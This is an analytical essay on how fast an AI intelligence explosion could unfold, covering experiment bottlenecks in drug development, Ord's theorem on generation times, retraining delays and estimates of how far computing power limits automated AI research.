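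Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but doctors in Oxford did not treat their first patient with the purified drug until 1941. Three years later, American factories were making enough for the Allied armies. More people and money greatly sped up the work, but it also helped that patients with severe infections recover or die within days. The same effort would not have shown so quickly whether a drug worked against a disease that takes twenty years to develop.

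### Replacing one test with another

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that there is a limit in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, a speed-up of 2.5, and the hour in the shop now takes up most of the time. But they expect an intelligent machine to work on that hour as well. It could, they argue:

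- find the answer in existing data and skip the test;
- find a faster test, or combine many quick and less reliable ones;
- answer several questions with one complicated experiment and untangle the results afterwards;
- build new equipment, such as a bacterium whose genes make all the drugs it wants to try;
- prepare for its ten best guesses at once, so that it does not need to know which is right.

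The faster tests and new equipment reduce d, while the other methods reduce n. Doctors already use the last method when they treat blood poisoning with an antibiotic that kills many kinds of bacteria, before the laboratory has identified the right drug. It works less well with cancer drugs, because a patient could not survive ten of them at full dose.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the Human Genome Project finished two years early because its researchers kept improving their methods. It took thirteen years instead of fifteen, which is only about 15% faster, but later progress is better evidence for their argument, since a hospital can now sequence a patient's genome in about a day. When machines do the work, a step that seems to require a fixed amount of time can become a thousand times faster.

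Einstein is their main example of thought replacing a test. They note that astronomers took eight years to confirm general relativity by measuring how the sun bends starlight, but that careful thinkers did not need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for the bending. That figure was half the correct one, and he corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, before anybody had measured the effect. The example is impressive, but general relativity consists of a few equations. A human cell contains thousands of kinds of interacting molecules, and nobody can derive their behaviour from a principle.

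Faster tests have a poor record in medicine when doctors do not fully understand the disease. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs against irregular heartbeats, since patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs made heartbeats more regular, which doctors could measure quickly. But in a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. A superintelligence might have foreseen this, but only if the data available at the time included evidence of the danger; otherwise, someone would still have had to run the trial and wait for the results.

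### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a more moderate forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He guesses that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Like Kelly, he rejects the idea that it could transform the world within days. He is also very sceptical that it could produce a century of progress in a single year, because experiments take time and even the cleverest researchers have to repeat some of them.

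Amodei's tenfold speed-up depends on his view that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way of measuring or altering living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many AI systems could look for them at the same time. Many came years after they had become possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

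We can use CRISPR to estimate how much time better thinking might save. Japanese researchers first described its repeating DNA in 1987, biologists showed in 2012 that they could use CRISPR to cut DNA at chosen sites, and British regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in November 2023. If the first 25 years were only a wait for the right idea, a perfect thinker could have cut the total from 36 years to 11, a speed-up of 3.3. This estimate is generous, because biologists worked out what CRISPR does partly by comparing it with virus genomes that nobody had sequenced in 1987. A tenfold speed-up would also require shortening the 11 years of development and trials.

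Amodei thinks this is possible because many trials are slow only because the drugs barely work. Statistics supports him. For a typical trial, a common rule of thumb is

patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect size)²

where the effect size compares the drug's benefit with the normal variation between patients. (It is measured in standard deviations.) A weak drug with an effect size of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while one with an effect size of 1 needs 16. Amodei expects trials of very effective drugs to take about a year, with a few attempts for each disease. In the formula for E, that means a d of one year and an n of perhaps five, which gives five years and fits his forecast.

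Even when a drug has a strong effect, researchers need many patients to detect rare harm. They need about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 10,000. Some harm also takes years to appear. From the 1940s, doctors gave the hormone diethylstilbestrol to millions of pregnant women, and in 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the daughters, who were by then in their teens or early twenties. No trial of any size could have found those cancers within a year. Healthy people who take a drug against ageing have more to lose from such a risk than people dying of cancer, who may accept it.

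Some claims about drugs against ageing can also be tested much sooner than others. Amodei includes a doubled lifespan among the possible achievements of his compressed century, but he admits in a footnote that nobody may know within those years whether it has worked. A large effect on old people could be detected sooner. About 7 per cent of people in their early eighties die each year, so if a drug quickly halved that rate, a trial with 2,000 people in each group would be expected to record about 70 deaths in the treated group and 140 in the control group in the first year. That would be strong evidence that the drug prolongs life, but confirming that a 40-year-old will live to 150 would take another 110 years.

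Someone who expects a faster take-off can object that a superintelligence would be far cleverer than Amodei's geniuses, who are only about as clever as the best people. Amodei answers that the returns to intelligence diminish because other factors increasingly limit progress. This seems right for waiting times, since greater intelligence cannot shorten a two-month follow-up. It is less clear for the choice of drugs, because choosing one that works at the first attempt saves whole rounds of trials, and a machine much better than Amodei's geniuses might do this more often.

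### A disputed discovery in a day

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that attack bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours, looking for genes that make reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected 3,500. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern, somewhat like the one in CRISPR, next to an unusual gene. Anthropic says such an analysis might take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

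Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre had shared unpublished drafts with Claude and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic denied training Claude on users' conversations and said its biologists could not read them. Mestre told CNN that he could not prove any misuse, and that he found it more plausible that the announcement had understated how much people guided the search.

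The dispute affects who deserves credit more than how long the work takes. Even if Claude made the discovery alone, it used DNA that people had collected from oceans, soil and other habitats, and data from a 2022 experiment. More importantly, nobody yet knows what the system does, and Amodei's suggestion that it could be a new way to edit genes is still a guess. Anthropic's scientists now have to find out through slow laboratory work. If that takes two years, cutting the search from two months to a day shortens the whole project by less than 8 per cent.

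### Mathematics without a laboratory

AI has moved much faster in mathematics, where researchers do not have to wait for anything to grow. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had disproved a famous 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems and that an average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro.

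If each group stands for one problem, the model made progress on roughly 9 per cent of the problems it tried, which is close to the 7.9 per cent of drugs that get from Phase 1 to the market. But a failed drug can take years to test and may harm patients, whereas a failed proof only wastes some computing time, so OpenAI could try thousands of problems and publish the successes.

Mathematicians can also check some proofs with Lean, a computer program that verifies every step of a proof written in its own language. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its model needed about 88 hours to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluid flow, and another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The equivalent check for a drug is a series of trials that takes ten years.

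Checking is nevertheless becoming the bottleneck in mathematics too. Only about 42 per cent of the main results in the October release had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one affected the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 more. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs may contain serious mistakes. OpenAI claims that one prompt to one AI agent produced nearly every paper, but Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat this as unverified until others can repeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more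 results on major math problems*.

Even with a Lean proof, people still have to confirm that it proves what the paper claims. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. The model took less than five days to find and verify the argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians were still trying to follow it two months after the announcement.

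## How short one round of AI self-improvement can become

Although AI research happens mostly on computers, a company with an idea for a better model still has to write the code, train the model for weeks or months, and test it before that model can help build the next one. The take-off time T is the total length of these rounds, so the loop-time objection depends on how short a round can become.

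In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) worked out how a minimum round length affects the growth curve. He calls the length of one round the generation time, by analogy with populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In an epidemic, it is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes.

### The usual growth equation

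Most recent models of self-improvement come from economics and use some form of a single equation. If A is the capability of AI systems at a given moment, then

rate at which A grows = kAʳ

The constant k sets the pace, and r determines how strongly progress speeds up as AI improves. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If r is below 1, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

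With r above 1, something stranger happens. Suppose that A starts at 1, r is 2 and k is 1 per year. A needs six months to reach 2, three more months to reach 4 and another six weeks to reach 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year, and at the end of that year the curve on the graph is vertical. Mathematicians call this a vertical asymptote, or a singularity. If A starts at 1, it comes after

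1 ÷ (k(r − 1)) years

With r at 1.1, each doubling is only about 7 per cent shorter than the last, but the curve still becomes vertical after ten years. The roboticist Hans Moravec noted in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, though perhaps a distant one. He had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough.

Whether r exceeds 1 depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers, which speeds up research, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. In the economists' version, r = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much additional researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from a model by Chan and colleagues, so r is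 1.39. If software efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, the efficiency curve becomes vertical after about 17 months.

Li and colleagues use these numbers only as an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to λ. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and β unchanged, r drops to 0.99 and there is no longer a singularity.

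Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Chan and colleagues regard the infinite value as the point where their model breaks down. In a well-known earlier case of such a breakdown, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population in 1960, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked within a few years of their paper and has since fallen by more than half. Defenders of the equation claim only that it fits for a while, but capability could still rise enormously in that time.

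Growth can also keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity at a finite date. If A grows at the rate A × log A, it rises as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. It overtakes every ordinary exponential but stays finite on every date. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm, so that A grows at the rate A × (log A)², produces a singularity again. In continuous equations, growth that accelerates without a singularity is only a narrow range between exponential and singular growth. Ord's main result is that such growth becomes the normal case for accelerating growth when improvement comes in rounds.

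### Ord's theorem

The usual equation assumes that every gain immediately speeds up the next one. That is close enough for some feedback loops, such as the howl between a microphone and its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl gets louder in steps that people often do not notice. A round of AI development can take months or years, a delay too long to ignore.

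Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n and ΔAₙ the capability gained in it. Ord proves that A reaches a singularity if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

where Σ means the sum over all rounds. In words, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time, and the gains have to add up without bound. Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps.

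Infinitely many rounds of self-improvement fit into a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough. If they last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on, a thousand rounds take about 7½ years, a million take about 14, and the total has no limit. If they last 1 year, ¼ year, ⅑ year and so on, all the rounds together take about 20 months. For capability to grow without limit in that time, it is enough for each round to add the same amount, and even shrinking gains work if their sum has no limit.

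If every round of self-improvement takes at least a month, capability cannot become infinite within ten years, however large the finite gain from each round. At most 120 rounds can finish in that time, and each adds a finite amount to a finite starting level. Suppose that capability starts at 2 and every monthly round squares it. It reaches 65,536 after four months and a number with more than 1,200 digits after a year, but it never becomes infinite.

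This example also shows that a shrinking doubling time does not prove that a singularity is coming. Every round takes a month, but each contains twice as many doublings as the last. The first round takes capability from 2 to 4, which is one doubling. The second takes it from 4 to 16, which is two doublings of half a month each, and the third contains four doublings of a quarter of a month each. Adding up the doubling times as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on would wrongly predict a singularity after two months, because that sum counts only one doubling of each length.

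People can make the same mistake with monthly growth figures. Ord imagines that some measure of intelligence grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. In the usual equation with r above 1, a rising growth rate always leads to a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would rise about 310-fold in the first year and never reach a vertical asymptote.

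Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion without dividing progress into separate rounds. In their equation, the current rate of progress depends on AI's capability a fixed time earlier. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity. With Chan's estimates, the number of digits in A grows in the long run by roughly 39 per cent over each delay period, which is still double-exponential growth.

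The theorem classifies growth by whether it ever becomes infinite, not by how fast it is in the first few years. Two of Ord's examples show the difference if the first round lasts a year. In one, round n lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years, yet there is no singularity. In the other, round n lasts slightly less time, 1/n¹·⁰¹ years, and adds only 1/n to A. This process does have a singularity, but it arrives after about a hundred years, and A grows less than twelvefold in the first ten. The process without a singularity is therefore the greater concern for the next decade.

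### Solomonoff's example and a floor of three months

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a self-improvement loop in the 1980s. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings finish within four years.

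Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed a slower start, with the cost of computing halving every four years. Once AI systems matched the whole human community of computer scientists, he expected the halving time to drop to two years. Further spending would buy more AI researchers, who would make computing costs fall even faster. Depending on the budget, his equations reached infinity in anywhere from under five to over twenty-one years, and in about eleven years on the budget he thought likely. He thought infinity was too high but expected at least hundredfold growth in those eleven years.

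Solomonoff thought his most critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. That is a reason to doubt the later rounds in the series. Researchers who think a thousand times faster may design a new kind of chip in an afternoon, but someone still has to build the machines that make it.

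Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, then called this too optimistic because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. But much weaker assumptions also led to a singularity. If computing power grows with the square of knowledge, the growth curve still becomes vertical, while if it grows only in proportion to knowledge, growth is merely exponential. So the series requires rounds that keep getting shorter without limit, but speed need not double in each one.

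Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, or 45 months in total. After that, every doubling takes three months, so capability grows 16-fold a year.

| Months since the start | Speed with no floor | Speed with a three-month floor | Speed if every round takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 48 | infinite | 32 | 4 |
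| 60 | – | 512 | 4 |
| 120 | – | about 540 million | 32 |

The floor removes the singularity. On the date when speed would have become infinite without the floor, it is 32 times its starting level. After ten years, however, it is about 17 million times what it would have been if every round had taken two years. The floor does not stop this growth, though a physical limit on chips might stop it well before then.

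If each round still doubles capability, a minimum round length of one year allows only a twofold increase per year, while a minimum of one month allows a 4,096-fold increase. The loop-time objection therefore depends on how long the minimum is. It is weak if it claims only that some minimum exists, since nearly everybody accepts that.

### Loops that take decades, months or seconds

AI can help to improve AI in many ways, and each has its own generation time. Ord's examples range from decades to seconds:

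- Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades.
- Designing better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months.
- Redesigning a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work, can take seconds.

Ord doubts that AI would get far using only the fastest loop, in which an agent repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold in extremely short rounds. It may make some useful improvements, but the model inside stays the same, so the agent would soon run out of good changes. If every rewrite adds half as much as the one before, even infinitely many rewrites add only twice as much as the first. To go further, the developer has to return to a slower loop and train a better model.

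Ord thinks self-improvement could shorten any of these loops substantially, but that each would probably reach a minimum. Growth would then depend on the gain per round. If every round added a fixed amount, capability would settle into a straight line, and if every round added a fixed percentage, it would settle into an exponential. He finds the exponential quite plausible and describes an explosion in four phases:

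1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at their pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and capability grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. Improvements become harder to find, growth slows, and capability levels off.

The growth in the second phase may look exactly like the approach to a singularity. An observer could fit the usual equation to it very closely and still be wrong about what follows, as von Foerster was about population.

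The last phase depends on where growth reaches a ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Energy and materials are also limited, since the solar system has only one star and reaching others takes a long time. But growth may stop much sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and so may the best possible neural network. Training data lacks much of what people know but never put into words. The AI that starts the process may also have a flaw that keeps it from getting far. Intelligence explosions could therefore stop at different levels, and one that stopped below superintelligence would never complete the take-off, however quickly it began.

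### Training as the slow step

Training time is the most obvious candidate for a minimum length of a round. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, estimates that a leading model takes about three months to train. It concludes that retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

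The argument is that developers can use better software to shorten training. Suppose a new method trains a model of the same quality with half the computation. A developer can train for the same time and get a smarter model, or get a model of the same quality in half the time. Forethought's best guess is that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles if retraining isn't needed, and six times if it is. The extra doubling is used entirely to halve the training time, so the acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer.

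Each time developers halve the training time, however, they give up some intelligence for speed. Cutting a 90-day run to 17 hours takes seven halvings, which use up a 128-fold gain in efficiency that could have made the model smarter. The argument also assumes that developers can parallelise training well enough. If they cannot, Forethought thinks retraining could slow an explosion much more.

A simple spreadsheet model in the same note gave larger delays. It starts when AI has just automated all AI research and algorithmic efficiency doubles every month, a rate about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half of the computing goes to research and half to retraining. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinite software efficiency, depending on how many software doublings it takes to double the pace of progress.

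| Doublings needed | No retraining | Initial run of 30 days | Initial run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delay is larger here because the spreadsheet models full automation as arriving suddenly, while training runs are still long. In the 20 per cent estimate, automation is gradual, so developers have already shortened their runs by the time progress becomes very fast. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training times fall first or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

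The spreadsheet still reaches infinity because it treats retraining as continuous, with no minimum length for a run. If there were any minimum, Ord's theorem would rule out reaching infinity. Forethought does not take the infinity literally, and expects AI to reach some other limit sooner. Ord discusses a similar idea from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who imagined AI systems repeatedly speeding up the training of their successors, but he notes that they do not claim this could continue for ever. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when training runs stop getting shorter.

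Neither side has good evidence about that. Training is also only part of a round. In 2025, Forethought put the gap between a company's leading models at one to two years, several times the length of a training run, so most of the time went on other work. Some of that work is thinking and programming, which AI could speed up greatly. Experiments and safety tests may be harder to shorten. For instance, testers may have to run a new model for a week to find out whether it stays reliable over a week of work.

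### How much speed the defenders need

A fast take-off does not require a singularity, because AI progress can be very fast and still finite. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess there is a 60 per cent chance that an explosion in AI software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20 per cent.

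Ord agrees that his theorem offers little reassurance. If AI research ran ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, it would produce a decade of progress every year. The growth curve would keep the same shape, but companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to notice a danger and respond.

Large gains per round also matter more to the length of a take-off than to the existence of a singularity. If superintelligence needs N more rounds and none can take less than T_min, then

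T ≥ N × T_min

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence requires a thousandfold improvement over human-level AI and that every round takes three months. If each round doubles capability, the take-off needs ten rounds and lasts two and a half years. If each round brings a tenfold gain, it needs three rounds and lasts nine months. A single round with a thousandfold gain would finish in three months. Larger gains per round can therefore shorten the take-off a great deal, although no gain can produce a singularity if every round takes three months.

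With rounds of this length, the loop-time objection rules out Bostrom's fast take-off, which lasts days at most. The exception would be an AI that became superintelligent through better scaffolds or more efficient use of its existing hardware, without anyone training a new model. Forethought accepts that such improvements could allow a very fast take-off. Ord's doubts about short loops count against this possibility, but they depend on his judgement of how soon such improvements would run out, which the theorem does not determine.

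A few months more or less make little difference to most of the predicted benefits. If a superintelligence needs ten years to develop and test drugs against ageing, patients will hardly notice whether the take-off lasted nine months or thirty. The difference matters much more to the people who have to keep the process under control, because a government may be able to pass a law in thirty months but not in nine.

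### What the theorem leaves open

Ord gives no figure for the minimum generation time, and his equations don't determine one. They also don't determine how much AI improves in each round, which may depend on whether developers have enough computing power and data. Rounds can also overlap, since researchers can improve software for the next model while the current one is still training. Ord notes that some loops have no clearly separate generations of AI. In those loops, it may be hard to say when one round ends and the next begins.

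We cannot tell from measurements of current progress whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on all the later rounds, and growth can speed up or slow down in those rounds. Ord would still count strongly accelerating returns as limited evidence for an explosion. Measures of intelligence are also rough, and near the boundary between singular and merely very fast growth, a small error can completely change the forecast.

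Chance adds more uncertainty. Li and colleagues studied a model in which useful ideas arrive at random, but more and more often as AI improves. Even someone who knew the exact average rates could give only a range of dates for the singularity. This range shrinks as the event approaches, but only in proportion to the time remaining. An observer who at first could not tell whether the singularity was six or twelve years away might later be unable to tell whether it was six or twelve weeks away.

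It is also unclear what A measures. Many recent models track the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI can do on the same chips. Ord calls growth in this efficiency a labour explosion, because it is like adding more AI researchers rather than making them cleverer. He considers these models something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at tasks where nobody has a clear way to score the answers.

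Some measures can even become infinite without a dramatic change in the system. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks is 99.9 per cent reliable. If it stops failing, the average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability rises only to 100 per cent. METR's time horizon, which the AI Futures Project used for its forecasts, is similar. An AI with an infinite horizon would complete the kinds of task in METR's test without failure, however long they were, but it could still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience.

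In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord himself thought that recursive self-improvement would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, though the interview's summary stresses the word "probably". He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from automatically checked results. These reports could show whether rounds are already getting shorter. They would also show how each round's time is divided between training and research, and so which of the two AI would have to speed up next.

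## Whether computing power and data slow automated AI research

AI researchers usually have to test a new idea by experiment. To test a change to the training method, for example, they train one small model with the change and another without it, then compare the two. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that experiments took about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

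Suppose a company's chips can run 500 experiments a week, and its 1,000 researchers already propose 1,000. If a million AI researchers take over, they may propose a million experiments a week, but the chips can still run only 500. The company still gains, because it can pick the best 500 of the million ideas and the AI researchers can design each experiment more carefully. But the AI researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.

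Applying Amdahl's law here would mean assuming that experiments are a fixed share of the work. Economists instead ask how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can replace the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other, like taxis and taxi drivers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of chips, a company that minimises its costs uses about 2 per cent more chips per worker if σ is 2, and about 0.5 per cent more if σ is 0.5.

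The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function. With K for computing power, L for research labour and equal weights on both, research output is

Y = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L). If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. The table shows how many times faster research becomes as labour increases and computing power stays fixed.

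| Elasticity σ | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1 million | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | no limit |

When the elasticity σ is below 1, there is always a limit to how fast research can go, however clever or numerous the researchers are. But the limit rises steeply as σ approaches 1, and at 0.83, a million times the labour still makes research 24 times as fast. A company could therefore have a bottleneck in the economists' sense and not notice it for a long time.

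Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what the elasticity means for a runaway process on a fixed stock of chips. They assume that AI systems can fully replace human researchers, so better software means more researchers. Capability explodes if r, the exponent in the usual growth equation, is above 1, and r is 1 + λ − β. The elasticity changes how much of λ, the effect of extra research effort, counts:

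- If σ is above 1, all of it counts, and r is 1 + λ − β.
- If σ is 1, only labour's share of it counts. With equal weights, r is 1 + ½λ − β.
- If σ is below 1, labour eventually adds nothing, and r falls to 1 − β.

If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, for example, r is 1.2 in the first case, 0.7 in the second and 0.2 in the third, so only the first leads to an explosion. In the third case, an explosion needs a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

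### Evidence from four companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the rental price of computing power and the amount of it used for research. Over those years computing power became far cheaper, while wages rose. If companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, computing power and employees are probably substitutes.

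The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, was 2.58. At that value, a company with a hundred times the labour and the same chips would do research more than thirty times as fast.

The second estimate uses the number of experiments instead of computing power. A company that trains larger models may need larger experiments too, since a technique that works in a small model can fail in a big one. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided research computing power by the computing power of the company's main training runs, which gives the number of experiments it could run near the size of its best models. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, because the best models grew so quickly. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from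 zero. If σ is zero, people and large experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Depending on the model, the same 27 observations therefore suggest that computing power either hardly limits automated research or limits it almost completely. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right.

Both numbers rest on weak data. Employee counts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The biggest problem is that nobody had figures for research computing power over time. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent roughly nine times as much on research computing as on training that year, although the two sources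 may count different things as research.

A wrong ratio does not distort the estimates if it stays constant. But a constant ratio means that every company could run the same number of large experiments in 2014 as in 2024. Only the number of employees changes in the second model, so the estimate near zero reflects hiring rather than any observed change in experiments. Whitfill and Wu admit that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

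The first estimate is not very stable either. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their checks as giving similar results, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling, though a high one of about 325 times the starting speed.

### Davidson's reply on compute

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calls the shortage of computing power the best objection to an explosion driven by software alone. He replies mainly to an argument by Epoch AI, which borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of workers and machines in American factories. As the table shows, that elasticity would keep AI research below six times its present speed forever. Other published estimates for the wider economy allow maximum speeds between 2 and about 100 times the present speed.

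Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. Most come from short periods in which the ratio of labour to machines changed by perhaps a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion might change it by a factor of a million. Over longer periods economists find higher elasticities, probably because firms reorganise around whatever is plentiful. Factories take years to reorganise, but fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a research programme in days or weeks.

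The elasticity in the factory studies is also estimated from hiring more of the same workers, so it leaves out the effect of cleverer ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. Their median guess was six times, though a guess from so few people is weak evidence.

Davidson's most useful argument is that better software lets companies run more experiments on the same chips, so the number of experiments can grow during a software explosion even if the number of chips doesn't. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to train a given model, a company can run twice as many experiments of that kind. A critic can answer, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, that only experiments near the size of the best models matter, and that these keep growing. Davidson replies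 that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the world can run fewer such experiments than before, yet progress has not slowed. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against one of 0.7, because companies also hired many more researchers over those years, who could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

In the comments, a reader imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. Bob could calculate from the factory elasticity that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make research only a few times faster. But today's companies, with ordinary human staff, are much more than a few times faster than Bob. Davidson did not find this example very convincing, because nobody in Bob's world would pay for chips that Bob had no time to use. Real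 companies pay enormous sums for both chips and researchers, which suggests that neither is a hard limit yet.

Davidson found another of the reader's arguments compelling, at least against the simplest version of the formula. The reader estimated that the computing power available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour has grown only a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If the elasticity were low, labour should have become a hard limit by now, and it has not. Davidson thought this argument was weaker against the version that counts large experiments, because their number has changed much less.

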